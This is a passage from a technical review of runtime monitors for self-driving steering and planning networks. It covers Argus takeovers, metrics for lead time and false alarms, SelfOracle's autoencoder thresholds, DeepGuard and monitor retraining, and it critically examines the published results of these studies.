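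An arbiter needs a criterion like this because disagreement alone is a poor reason to switch. Two good planners may take the same bend differently. If the arbiter always picks the conventional trajectory when the two differ, the car loses the advantages of the learned model, but if it waits until one trajectory clearly leaves the lane, it may have too little time to switch.

### Argus, a monitor that takes control

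Most studies of learned monitors stop once the alarm is raised. Some that go further use simplified settings. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) mentions Simplex-Drive, which avoids collisions in a highway simulator but does not have to interpret real sensor data. The paper's own system, Argus, took control from the end-to-end planners TCP, UniAD and VAD in CARLA.

Argus has a monitor, a gate and a fallback. The monitor maps the surroundings from the car's cameras and predicts how the car and other road users will move over the next three seconds. It checks for collisions, ignored stop signals, and stalling, in which the car stands still for no good reason. The gate counts the monitor's warnings and takes control from the planner once they reach a threshold. For collisions and stop signals, the threshold is four warnings in the last five checks. The fallback then plans a path around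 obstacles and road edges and sets the speed with a standard car-following model. The planner gets control back after 20 checks in a row without a hazard.

Wang and colleagues ran the planners with and without Argus on the 220 short Bench2Drive routes and 20 long ones. These are the shares of short routes completed in time and without a violation, and the collisions per kilometre on them:

| Planner | Routes completed, alone | Routes completed, with Argus | Collisions per km, alone | Collisions per km, with Argus |
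|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.55% | 32.73% | 8.23 | 4.31 |
| UniAD | 14.09% | 39.55% | 10.66 | 4.90 |
| VAD | 17.27% | 39.09% | 10.67 | 5.16 |

The paper's headline figure is a 64.38% reduction in violations with Argus, averaged over the three kinds of violation and both sets of routes. No planner completed a long route without a violation, with or without Argus.

These results show that an alarm can lead to a useful intervention in closed loop, but they do not cover lane departures. The fallback treats road edges as barriers when it plans a path, but the monitor does not check whether the planner is about to cross one, so a car could drift onto an empty verge without triggering a takeover.

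In a smaller test with UniAD on ten routes, Wang and colleagues also varied how many warnings Argus needed before taking over. When one warning was enough, Argus caught every violation, but only 30% of its takeovers were necessary. When it needed four out of five, it still caught every violation, and 66.7% of takeovers were necessary. When it needed eight out of ten, it caught only half the violations, and the share of completed routes fell from 60% to 20%. Ten routes are too few to identify the best setting, but a longer wait can clearly do more harm than good.

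That wait could be a problem on the road. Each check took about 365 ms, mostly to build the map from camera images, so four in a row would take roughly 1.5 seconds in a real car with the same hardware, half the period over which Argus looks ahead. The car-following model also uses a braking parameter of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on dry road, so a real fallback might have to begin earlier.

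A better fallback made the same monitor more useful. On the ten routes, VAD completed 20% with a fallback that used only the basic car-following model, and 60% with one that could also steer around obstacles and slow down for every road user on a collision course. Scoring only the alarms would not show this difference.

### False alarms in traffic

On the full set of routes, an average of 63.9% of Argus's takeovers came within three seconds before a violation, so more than a third counted as unnecessary. This count is imperfect, because a successful takeover prevents the violation that would have justified it. The planners still drove better overall with Argus, probably because the fallback could keep driving through traffic, and an unnecessary takeover by a competent fallback may change very little.

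Unnecessary braking is more dangerous. Suppose a false alarm makes a car brake at 3 m/s² from 30 mph while another car follows one second behind. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, they must brake at about 3.9 m/s² to avoid a collision. If the first car brakes at 6 m/s², the driver behind would need nearly 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage. UN Regulation No. 157, as reproduced by Lexploria, sets a minimum distance to the vehicle in front, calculated as speed multiplied by a time gap. But an automated car can't control how closely someone follows it. Wang and colleagues cite a pile-up in a tunnel that happened after a Tesla, allegedly in self-driving mode, braked suddenly.

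A false alarm that hands control to a backup lane keeper is usually milder, but it can make driving less safe if the backup handles the conditions worse than the network does. For example, a monitor may raise an alarm in fog that the network can handle. If the backup needs clear lane markings, it will take over unable to detect the lane.

With a human fallback, false alarms also affect how the driver responds to later requests. Liang, Calvert and van Lint cite research showing that drivers may assume a very early request is a false alarm and decide not to respond. A request for help ten seconds ahead gives the driver enough time, but the road may still look normal when it arrives.

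## How lead time and false alarms are measured

Testing a monitor produces a score for every image and a record of when the car went out of bounds. To turn these into results, researchers need a rule for deciding which alarms were correct, which came too late and which were false. They use very different rules, so the same monitor can succeed under one and fail under another.

### Three scoring schemes

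Stocco and Calzana work backwards from each event. The 50 images just before it are the reaction period, which is reserved for the fallback to act, so an alarm there comes too late to count. The 30 images before that are the anomalous window, and an alarm there counts as detecting the event. Earlier driving is divided into normal windows, also 30 images long, in which every alarm is false. The 60 images after an event are a healing period, when the car is getting back on the road, and Stocco and Calzana exclude them from scoring. At ten images per second, roughly the simulator's rate, an alarm is correct only if it comes between 8 and 5 seconds before the event.

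An event that follows too soon after another has no anomalous window, so the results exclude it. The dataset contains 765 collisions and out-of-bounds events, but the results for one of SelfOracle's best versions cover only 526, probably for this reason.

Grewal and colleagues use one-second windows and give each window the highest score of any image in it, so one odd image is enough to raise an alarm that averaging would suppress. They check separately for a warning 1, 2 and 3 seconds before each event. Their description does not make it entirely clear where each window lies, but if the windows end 1, 2 and 3 seconds before the event, the nearest one runs from 2 seconds to 1 second before it. They count false alarms only on separate drives in nominal conditions, so an alarm in fog long before an event counts as neither correct nor false.

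Liang and colleagues score monitors for large planners, at 20 frames per second. From each route with an event, they take the first event and check whether the monitor raised an alarm in the two seconds before it. The share of events with such an alarm is the event recall. The lead time runs from the earliest alarm in those two seconds to the event, and a missed event gets a lead time of zero. The average over all N events is the penalised lead time:

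pLead = (1/N) Σ lead_i

This scheme has no reaction period, so an alarm a twentieth of a second before the event counts as a detection. Frames outside the two-second windows are safe frames, and the threshold limits false alarms to at most 5% of them. The events were collisions and rule violations, but the same calculation works for lane departures.

### One drive, three verdicts

Suppose a car drives through rain for 68 seconds and then leaves the road. Monitors A and B both raise a half-second alarm at 30 seconds, when the car passes through a shadow. Monitor A raises another half-second alarm 1.8 seconds before the departure, and monitor B raises one 6.5 seconds before it.

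| Scoring scheme | Monitor A | Monitor B | Alarm at 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous window 8 to 5 s before the event | missed | detected | false, in 1 of 20 normal windows |
| One-second windows ending 1, 2 and 3 s before | detected at 1 s, missed at 2 s and 3 s | missed at all three | not counted |
| Two-second window with pLead | detected, lead 1.8 s | missed, lead 0 s | false, on 10 of 1,320 safe frames |

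Monitor B does better under Stocco and Calzana's scheme, and monitor A does better under the other two. The one-second windows end 1, 2 and 3 seconds before the event. If they began at those times instead, A's detection would move from the 1-second test to the 2-second test.

For a backup lane keeper, A's alarm would probably be early enough, but an average driver would need B's.

The alarm at 30 seconds does not affect the result under the one-second scheme, because the drive was not in nominal conditions. Accident prediction from dashcam video has a similar problem. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) compares three very different curves of predicted risk that get similar scores because the usual metrics cover only selected intervals.

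### What the summary numbers mean

Let TP be the number of events with a timely alarm, FN the number of missed events, FP the number of false alarms and TN the number of safe windows without an alarm. Then:

- recall R = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision P = TP / (TP + FP)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

All three depend on the threshold. Lowering it usually raises both recall and the false positive rate, and plotting recall against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve is the AUROC from the section on out-of-bounds events. The AUROC does not depend on how rare events are, but it averages over all false positive rates, including rates too high for any driver to accept.

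Some studies also report the area under the precision-recall curve. For a random monitor, this area equals the share of windows that precede an event, so this baseline changes with the test. When Liang and colleagues lengthened the window before each event from one to three seconds, the same monitor's area for the DriveTransformer planner rose from 0.176 to 0.315, while its AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.803.

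Grewal and colleagues combine precision and recall into one number, the F3 score:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

In terms of counts, the F3 score is 10TP / (10TP + 9FN + FP). The denominator includes each missed event nine times and each false alarm once. A monitor with 95% recall and 25% precision gets an F3 of 0.74, while one with 70% recall and 95% precision gets 0.72. The F1 score, which weights missed events and false alarms equally, would be 0.40 for the first monitor and 0.81 for the second.

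Grewal and colleagues justify the weighting by the serious consequences of missing a safety-critical failure. Under this weighting, avoiding one miss is worth at least nine false alarms. That tradeoff is more reasonable for a fallback that keeps driving than for one that brakes hard.

*TriDrive* (2026), a study of driver monitoring, notes that penalised lead time (pLead), which counts each missed event as zero, mixes timing with coverage. A monitor that catches every event one second ahead has the same pLead, 1 second, as one that catches half of them two seconds ahead. If the fallback needs 1.5 seconds, only the second monitor gives useful warnings, and only for half the events.

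A better measure is the share of all events that the monitor detects early enough for a stated fallback. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) predicts when drivers will switch off an assistance system. At one threshold, its model detected 33.1% of all switch-offs, but only 19.8% of all switch-offs at least a second early.

### From windows to alarms per hour

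An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a false positive rate of 1% means 12 false alarms an hour. With one-second windows, it means 36. The five threshold levels that Grewal and colleagues tried correspond to expected rates from 5% down to 0.001% of windows, or from 180 false alarms an hour to one every 28 hours with one-second windows. A few laps of a simulator track are far too short to check the lowest rate, so its accuracy depends on how well a fitted curve describes very rare scores.

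Suppose a car would leave its lane once in ten hours, and a monitor catches 90% of these departures but raises 12 false alarms an hour. In ten hours, it raises 120 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones, so its precision is 0.9/120.9, or about 0.7%. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be 0.0075%.

This problem rarely shows up in tests because they contain so many events. In the 72 simulations of Stocco and Calzana, the cars failed about every 90 seconds of driving in darkness or bad weather. The monitor in the example would have a precision of 99% and an F3 of 0.91 in a test with equal numbers of event and safe windows, but its F3 on the road would be 0.07.

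Different false alarm rates are also easy to confuse. Stocco and Calzana report that one version of SelfOracle raised false alarms in 1,027 windows, or 11.9% of the normal windows in changed conditions. *Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems Using Autoencoders*, a poster by Stocco, Weiss and colleagues about the same work, converts this to 84 false alarms out of 765. The 84 is 11% of the number of events, which is unrelated to the number of false alarms. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, one threshold gives a false alarm rate of 5.3% per interval and 10.0% per window, and the paper warns that neither is a rate per hour of driving.

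Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, call more than one false alarm a minute unacceptable, and they report recall and lead time only below a maximum false alarm rate. By default, this maximum is 10% of half-second clips, or 12 clips a minute, though several of these clips may belong to one long alarm.

Measuring false alarms per hour requires continuous recordings. *costream* (2025), a study of wearable fall detectors, points out that a collection of pre-cut windows has no elapsed time to divide by. On continuous recordings, one detector caught 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour, and 94% with 3.41.

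The recordings also have to be long enough to measure a low false-alarm rate. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor raises no false alarms in T hours, its true rate could still be as high as 3/T per hour (with 95% confidence). After 50 minutes without a false alarm, that is 3.6 an hour. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested their collision monitor on 50 minutes of driving and state that they could not measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour (*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*).

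### What random alarms would score

A lead time is hard to judge without knowing what a monitor would achieve by luck. Suppose a monitor raises alarms at random on 5% of frames, independently of each other and of the road. Score it as Liang and colleagues do, with 20 frames per second and a two-second window. The chance that none of the 40 frames before an event has an alarm is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, so the monitor catches 87% of events. If k is the number of frames between the earliest alarm in the window and the event, the expected penalised lead time is

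pLead = (1/20) Σ k × 0.05 × 0.95^(40−k) ≈ 1.17 s

with k running from 1 to 40.

Liang and colleagues tested four monitors on each of three planners at the same 5% rate. None of the 12 combinations reached 87% event recall, and only one had a pLead above 1.17 seconds. That does not make them worse than chance. Consecutive camera images are much alike, so real scores change slowly and alarms come in clusters, and a cluster uses up many false frames in one place. The next table shows what random alarms score when they also come in clusters. In every row the alarm is on for 5% of frames:

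| Random alarms | Events caught | pLead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent single frames | 87% | 1.17 s |
| 0.35 s long, one every 7 s | 33% | 0.38 s |
| 1 s long, one every 20 s | 15% | 0.20 s |

One monitor in the comparison separated DriveTransformer's dangerous frames from its safe ones about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.496. It still caught 32% of events, with a pLead of 0.34 seconds, which is close to the second row. On VAD, another monitor caught slightly more events than Liang and colleagues' own monitor (74% against 71%), although it raised alarms on fewer of the frames just before events (11% against 56%). Scattered alarms would explain how it caught so many events with alarms on so few of those frames.

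A fair baseline has to preserve the way alarms cluster in time. One way to do this is to shift a monitor's whole alarm record by a random amount of time, score it against the same events, and repeat this many times. If the real record does no better than the shifted ones, the monitor has not predicted anything.

### Counting false alarms as episodes

Clustering also distorts the number of false alarms. If an alarm stays on for four seconds in a tunnel, the driver gets one false alarm, but counting frames at 20 frames per second gives 80. Eighty separate one-frame alarms would give the same count but be far more disruptive. *DQE* (2026), a study of metrics for detecting anomalies in time series, finds that most metrics give the same score to one long false alarm and to several scattered ones with the same total duration.

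Stocco and Calzana count a run of false-alarm windows as one false alarm, because the first alarm would already have started the fallback. They leave the repeats out of the analysis, which makes the false positive rate hard to interpret. Their results cover 16,242 normal windows for a version of SelfOracle that never raised an alarm, but only 8,649 for the version with 1,027 false alarms. If all the missing windows were repeats, the second version's alarm was on in about 53% of normal windows, in episodes that lasted 25 seconds on average. The published rate of 11.9% measures neither the number of interruptions per hour nor the share of time in alarm.

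Xiong and colleagues count false episodes directly. They define one as an unbroken run of alarms with no dangerous frame during the run or in the three seconds after it. They compare monitors at 0.5, 1 and 2 false episodes per minute. Lowering the threshold can join neighbouring runs, so the count may fall as the monitor gets worse. If the alarm is always on, each recording contains only one episode. To handle this, Xiong and colleagues lower the threshold only until the rate first reaches the limit. Also reporting the share of time in alarm would make it clear when a monitor hardly ever switches off.

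*Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026), which is about predicting sudden losses of the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, uses a stricter rule. It counts only one alarm per event as correct and treats every late or duplicate alarm as false. For a car, a duplicate alarm matters only if it causes another takeover, which happens if the network is already back in control but not while the fallback is still driving.

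### Credit for unrelated alarms

An alarm raised shortly before an event may be unrelated to it. Zhao and colleagues found that earlier studies of accident prediction measured lead time from any alarm before the crash, even one about an unrelated hazard. This sometimes produced lead times above three seconds. They count only alarms raised after the first visible sign of the accident, which human annotators had marked. This limits the average lead time to at most 1.86 seconds on one dataset and 1.66 on the other.

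The first sign of a lane departure is hard to date, because the drift may begin two seconds before the event while the fog that caused it arrived a minute earlier. If an alarm stays on for a whole foggy lap, every departure in that lap appears to have an early warning. Stocco and Calzana found that their monitors still predicted failures fairly well about six seconds ahead, but they caution that the continuously changing weather on their tracks may partly explain this. A better test would compare the seconds before each departure with safe driving in the same fog, to check whether the monitor can identify the bend where the car will leave the road.

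The length of the window also limits the lead time. With one trained monitor on DriveTransformer, Liang and colleagues measured a pLead of 0.38 seconds in a one-second window and 0.98 seconds in a three-second window. As a share of the window's length, pLead fell from 38% to 33%.

If a window extends up to the event, a monitor can also get credit for noticing a failure that is already under way. *TriDrive* even accepts alerts up to three seconds after an event has begun. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies drivers taking over from an assistance system, and separates detecting a takeover from predicting one. The models that best detected the start of a takeover relied largely on the driver's inputs. Without those inputs, and with each window ending before the takeover began, every model did little better than the base rate. A lane monitor may likewise score well by reacting to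 a car whose wheels are almost on the line. A reaction period prevents this if it is at least as long as the fallback needs.

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

In a car, the threshold has to be fixed before the drive. A researcher who chooses it after seeing the test results can pick the value that happens to suit those drives. *DQE* describes it as common practice for researchers to use whichever threshold gives the best score for each model and each recording.

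Grewal and colleagues derive five candidate thresholds from nominal driving, but report each monitor at whichever one gave it the best results. Liang and colleagues set the thresholds for their main comparison on the test routes themselves, so that each monitor has a false positive rate of at most 5% there. This makes the comparison between monitors fairer, but a car could not set its threshold using a drive it has yet to make. They also tested thresholds set in advance on other routes. On 220 new routes, these gave false positive rates ranging from 2.66% for VAD to 6.36% for DriveTransformer, more than twice as high.

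Stocco and Calzana set their thresholds without using any failures. The version of SelfOracle discussed above had a target false positive rate of 5% and a measured rate of 4.6% on new drives in normal conditions. In darkness and bad weather, the published rate was more than twice as high, even without the repeats. A threshold chosen fairly can therefore still give too many false alarms in conditions it was not set for. The test should use new roads and weather, and report the measured false positive rate alongside the recall.

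### Alarms that change nothing

All three schemes score alarms that have no effect on the car. In real driving, the first alarm would start the fallback and change what happens next. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm ten seconds before a sharp bend, and the fallback slows the car enough to get round safely. In the recording, nothing slows the car, and it leaves the road. The schemes of Stocco and Calzana and of Liang and colleagues would both count this helpful alarm as false and the event as missed. An alarm may also count as correct even if the fallback could not have kept the car on the road.

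If the fallback acts, the failures it prevents are not recorded, as with Argus. One solution is to simulate each drive twice from the same starting conditions. The run without the fallback shows whether the car would have failed, and the run with it shows whether the alarm helped.

Xiong and colleagues made such a comparison for collisions, with 50 pairs of runs for each of 20 simulated scenarios and braking to a standstill as the fallback. But every scenario was dangerous by design, so a monitor that braked at the start of every run might also have prevented many collisions, with no penalty for stopping unnecessarily. To measure the harm from unnecessary stops, the simulation also has to include long stretches of ordinary driving in traffic, where every false alarm starts the fallback and any collision or lane departure that follows counts against the monitor.

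## Monitors that judge the camera image

Monitors that judge the camera image raise an alarm when the image is unlike the steering network's training data, on the assumption that the network steers worse in unfamiliar conditions. They don't need examples of past failures. The best known is SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues published in 2020. Researchers still use it as a baseline.

### Scoring an image with an autoencoder

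SelfOracle gets its score from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The encoder turns the image x into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder turns the code into a new image x′. The code is too short to hold every detail, so the autoencoder must rely on regularities in its training images, such as where the road, grass and sky usually are. It trains only on images from nominal conditions, so it rebuilds a sunny stretch of track fairly well and a dark or rainy one badly.

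The difference between the two images is the reconstruction error, which serves as the score:

d(x, x′) = (1/WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

W and H are the width and height of the image in pixels, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum covers every pixel in every channel.

Stocco and Calzana tried four autoencoders: a simple one with a single hidden layer, a deep one with five layers, a convolutional one and a variational one. A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. According to Stocco and Tonella, the original variational version compressed each image to two numbers. A fifth design, a recurrent network called an LSTM, predicted the current image from the preceding ones, so its error measured how unexpected the new image was.

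### From scores to a threshold

To set the threshold, SelfOracle collects the reconstruction errors of normal images and fits a Gamma distribution to them. This is a curve for positive quantities with a long tail to the right, described by a shape α and a rate β. The user chooses an acceptable false alarm rate ε, and the threshold θ is the error that the fitted curve exceeds with probability ε:

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

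where F is the cumulative Gamma distribution. Counting large errors directly would be unreliable, because they are rare in normal driving. Above the largest error in the data, the estimated false alarm rate would be zero.

For the variational autoencoder on DAVE-2's images, Stocco and Calzana obtained a shape of 15 and a rate of 392. The mean error is then 15/392, or 0.038, and the thresholds are:

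| Accepted false alarm rate | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.076 |

A score of 0.060 would therefore raise an alarm at the 5% setting but not at the 1% setting. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the mean error corresponds to a typical difference of 0.20 per pixel, and the 5% threshold to only slightly more, 0.24.

These values apply only to the autoencoder that produced them. An illustration in Stocco and Calzana's technical report uses a threshold of 0.025 and shows errors from 0.0137 in the most familiar scene to 0.0588 in the least familiar. At that threshold, an average image from the fitted distribution above would raise an alarm.

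The theoretical case for the Gamma distribution is weak. Stocco and Calzana assume that each pixel's error is normally distributed, which would make the sum of the squared errors roughly follow a Gamma distribution. But a colour image of 66 by 200 pixels has nearly 40,000 pixel values, and if their errors were independent and similar in size, the shape parameter would be half that number, or nearly 20,000. A shape parameter of 15 corresponds to only 30 independent errors. Neighbouring pixels evidently tend to be wrong together, and some scenes are harder to rebuild than others, so the Gamma distribution is useful only if it fits the data.

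Stocco and Calzana take the false positive rate of 4.6% in normal conditions, close to the 5% target, as support for the fit. But at the 1% setting the rate was only 0.2%, and the close match at 5% is partly luck, because two effects push the rate in opposite directions. The threshold comes from single images, but SelfOracle applies it to a moving average of the last few errors, which removes some false alarms. The test then counts windows of 30 images, which gives each window 30 chances of a false alarm.

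### How many failures SelfOracle predicted

In the 72 simulations, the three steering networks were DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, and an alarm had to come roughly five to eight seconds before an event to count as correct. These are the combined results for all three networks at the 5% setting:

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate, changed conditions | False positive rate, nominal conditions | Precision | AUROC |
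|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28.3% | 0.924 |
| Simple autoencoder | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 29.8% | 0.907 |
| Deep autoencoder | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 30.2% | 0.911 |
| LSTM | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 31.5% | 0.915 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 19.4% | 0.864 |
| DeepRoad | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 12.1% | 0.799 |

The variational autoencoder caught 76% of the events for DAVE-2 and Epoch and 81% for Chauffeur. Overall, it raised about two and a half false alarms for every correct one. The simple autoencoder did almost as well.

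The LSTM caught only 9.8% of events because the Gamma threshold was far too high for its scores. Those scores still separated dangerous windows from safe ones nearly as well as the variational autoencoder's (AUROC 0.915 against 0.924). Low recall at one threshold may therefore be due more to the threshold than to the monitor.

At the 1% setting, the variational autoencoder's recall fell to 56%, and it raised false alarms in 5.2% of windows in changed conditions. The simple autoencoder had a slightly higher recall of 60%. Stocco and Calzana mention 0.1% and 0.01% as examples of acceptable false alarm rates, but found that below 1% the monitor caught almost nothing.

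The introduction to an early version of the paper, Stocco and Calzana's 2019 preprint, overstates SelfOracle's performance. It reports a recall of 77% with a false alarm rate of 1% in nominal driving conditions. In the preprint's results table, the 77% recall belongs to the 5% setting, where the measured false alarm rate was 4.6%. Recall at the 1% setting was 56%. The published version has the same table but drops the sentence about 1%.

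DeepRoad, the comparison in the last row, also detects images unlike the training data, but without an autoencoder. It passes each image through VGG19, a network trained to recognise everyday objects, and reduces the result to three numbers. The score is the average distance to the nearest training images. DeepRoad caught fewer than half as many events as the variational autoencoder and took about 45 ms per image, against 3 ms. Its original code was not available, so Stocco and Calzana wrote their own version. This version was probably no weaker than the original, since it compared each image with 3,000 sampled training images instead of 600. Even so, DeepRoad is not a strong baseline, because it reduces a whole road scene to three numbers.

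### The six-second claim

According to the abstract, SelfOracle can predict 77% of misbehaviours "up to six seconds in advance". The six-second figure comes from a separate analysis, in which Stocco and Calzana varied the length of the reaction period and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Performance fell only slightly, even 60 images before the misbehaviour, though the steadily changing weather may partly explain why the drop was so small.

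The timing of the weather supports that explanation. If fog thickened steadily for the first half of its 60-second cycle and the car failed when the fog had reached 80% of its range, the fog was at 60% six seconds earlier. Camera images from those two moments would look similar, and both might exceed the threshold. SelfOracle may therefore have detected bad weather several seconds before the car failed, without detecting anything that indicated where the car would leave the road.

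### Unusual images and impending failures

The main objection to these monitors is that an unusual image does not necessarily mean the car is about to leave its lane. A steering network may cope well with light rain, a new billboard or a field that has turned yellow, but fail at a familiar-looking bend in sunshine.

Both errors occur because the score averages the squared error over all pixels. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an image starts with the mean error of 0.038. If a cloud darkens every pixel by 0.15 and the autoencoder does not reproduce the change, the error rises by about 0.15², or 0.0225, to 0.061. This exceeds the 5% threshold, even though the road is as visible as before. If instead a worn lane marking that covers 1% of the image vanishes, and each of its pixels is wrong by 0.5, the error rises by only 0.0025, to 0.041. The monitor then raises no alarm, even if the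 steering network depended on that marking.

SelfOracle had a higher false positive rate in changed conditions partly because it flagged unfamiliar but harmless images. Stocco and Calzana point out that the injected weather was often too mild to cause a failure. Their data provide much less evidence about failures on familiar images, because nearly all the failures happened in darkness or bad weather.

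Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make the objection in general form in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that differ from the training data. They argue that researchers should instead judge a monitor by how well it catches wrong outputs, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. In their experiments, comparing monitors by how well they spotted unusual inputs did not reveal which one caught errors best. Stocco and Calzana's test largely meets this standard because it scored alarms against actual crashes and departures, but the objection still applies to what SelfOracle measures.

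A collision study also supports the objection. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) looked for near misses in recorded CARLA drives, then reran each scene with slightly altered traffic to see whether the car would crash. Choosing the moments by forecasting the vehicles' movements exposed 38% more failures than choosing them with SelfOracle, and 129% more than choosing at random. A car about to cross the road can look ordinary in the image. But the figures also imply that using SelfOracle exposed about 66% more failures than random choice, so unusual images did carry some information about danger.

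One argument for image-based monitors is that they can learn from normal images alone, whereas nobody has examples of every future failure. Stocco and Calzana point out that unexpected conditions are by definition unknown during training, since developers would otherwise use them to train a better network. Testing before release can find a bend where the network always fails in sunshine, and developers can then fix the problem. It is harder to prepare for weather or scenery that nobody thought to test. The argument is weaker for rare failures on familiar roads, which testing can easily miss.

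Another option is to combine novelty detection with failure prediction. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) did this for a simulated robot arm that assembled nuts and threaded objects. One module detected unfamiliar states, another predicted failures, and the robot performed better with both than with either alone. The novelty detector responded to coarse differences but could miss subtle changes at critical moments, which the failure detector picked up. Driving has similar critical moments, such as the entrance to a sharp bend, but an experiment with a robot arm cannot show how much a car would gain.

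Monitors can also use information that the image lacks. The best monitor in Advani's audit of VAD predicted large average planning errors with an AUROC of 0.924 without using the camera image, but it had to be trained on labelled errors. Grewal and colleagues found that measures of a network's own uncertainty outperformed SelfOracle for small steering networks.

### DeepGuard and its safety guards

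Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, connected a monitor like SelfOracle to a set of responses, which they call safety guards. DeepGuard uses an autoencoder trained in sunshine, smooths its errors over time, and chooses a response according to the size of the error:

| Reconstruction error | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.050 to 0.055 | the network keeps driving, in case the unusual scene soon passes |
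| 0.055 to 0.059 | a lane departure warning asks the driver to take over |
| 0.059 to 0.069 | the car also slows down |
| 0.069 or more | the car brakes to a stop, and the driver takes over |

Hussain and colleagues chose these limits after watching the car in the simulator, where most collisions happened at errors above 0.069. DeepGuard rates a situation as more dangerous when the image is more unusual. It treats an error above 0.055 as a sign that the car is no longer following the centre of the lane, although it does not measure the car's position. Dense fog on a straight road could therefore cause it to stop a car that is driving well.

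In the Udacity simulator, DeepGuard's best version predicted 94% of events for Chauffeur, 84% for DAVE-2 and 80% for Epoch. Hussain and colleagues conclude that DeepGuard outperforms SelfOracle, but the two were tested on different tasks. Their SelfOracle results are identical to those in the 2020 paper, where alarms in the last few seconds before an event came too late to count. DeepGuard's test had no such reaction period, so an alarm just before the car left the road could count as a correct prediction. Hussain and colleagues also report that prediction was easier closer to the event.

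The safety guards reportedly prevented 87% to 89% of the predicted events, depending on the steering network. They prevented a smaller share of all events, because they could not act on those that DeepGuard missed. With the best version for each network, that share was 85% for Chauffeur, 74% for DAVE-2 and 71% for Epoch.

Even these figures are hard to interpret. A stopped car cannot leave the road, so enough emergency stops would prevent nearly every event. Hussain and colleagues do not compare each run with an identical one with the guards off, so some of the events counted as prevented might not have happened anyway. For DAVE-2, the best version raised 309 false alarms and 184 correct ones. The paper does not say how many of the false alarms led to an emergency stop, and the tracks had no other cars that could hit a stopped car from behind.

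### Retraining the monitor on data from the road

An autoencoder can also raise false alarms in normal conditions. Stocco and Tonella traced many of them to an imbalance in the training images. If a track has long stretches of open road and only one bridge, few of the training images show the bridge, so the autoencoder rebuilds it poorly. The monitor then raises an alarm there on every lap, even if the steering network crosses the bridge without difficulty.

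One solution was to retrain the monitor on images it had wrongly flagged. This takes less work than retraining the steering network because the monitor is an autoencoder, which learns from the images alone and doesn't need a correct steering angle for each one.

It is hard to decide which alarms were false. Stocco and Tonella selected an image if its reconstruction error was above the threshold but the car seemed to be driving well. They tested two signs of good driving. One was the car's distance from the centre of the track, which had to be below 1.5 m on the lake and mountain tracks and below 0.5 m on the narrower jungle track. The other was the steering network's uncertainty. To measure it, they ran each image through the network 128 times with different parts switched off at random, and calculated how much the steering angle varied.

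They also compared two ways of using the selected images. The older method changes the training set by removing some of the images that the autoencoder already rebuilds well and adding copies of the flagged ones. The newer method, confidence-driven weighted retraining, keeps every image once but gives it a weight that depends on its reconstruction error. If the weight is proportional to the error, an image with four times the error of another initially counts 16 times as much in training, because both its error and its weight are four times as large.

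The next table shows averages over the three tracks for weighted retraining, with distance from the centre as the sign of good driving. The false alarms come from sunny laps, and the recall is for failures in rain, three seconds ahead:

| Length of the code | False alarms before | False alarms after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 156 | 60 | 66% | 72% |
| 16 numbers | 149 | 3 | 73% | 91% |

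The longer code helped a great deal. Stocco and Tonella conclude that two numbers were too few to capture the differences between the training images. With a very long code, though, the autoencoder may also rebuild unfamiliar images well, and their scores would stay low.

The fall in false alarms from 149 to 3 overstates the benefit, however, because Stocco and Tonella counted them with the threshold from before retraining, which was set so that about 5% of normal images would exceed it. Retraining lowered the errors on normal images, so fewer exceeded the old threshold. In use, their method calculates a new threshold after retraining. If 5% of normal images again exceed it, the false alarm rate should return to about 5%, and any benefit would have to come from higher recall.

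Recall rose even though the threshold stayed the same and the retraining images showed only sunny weather. The extra training may have fitted the autoencoder more closely to sunny scenes, making rain stand out more.

Retraining can also make the autoencoder worse at rebuilding scenes it used to rebuild well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary road may then trigger alarms. Weighted retraining changed the errors on such scenes less than the older method, but did not eliminate the problem.

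More seriously, the monitor can learn to treat a hazard as normal. Suppose a car drives through light fog on straight roads for several weeks and stays near the centre of its lane. The selection rule classes the alarms as false, although good driving on straight roads is weak evidence that the network can handle a sharp bend. The monitor then learns to rebuild foggy images. If the car later leaves its lane on a sharp bend in the same fog, the score stays low and no alarm sounds.

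Stocco and Tonella recognise this risk and say that it did not occur in their experiments. But they selected retraining images only from sunny laps, so the monitor had little chance to learn to treat a hazard as normal. A stricter test would retrain it on successful drives in mild fog and then measure its recall at difficult bends in the same fog. The choice of limit also matters, because a limit of 1.5 m means that images from a car 1.4 m off centre can enter the training set as examples of good driving.

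### Image-based monitors since 2025

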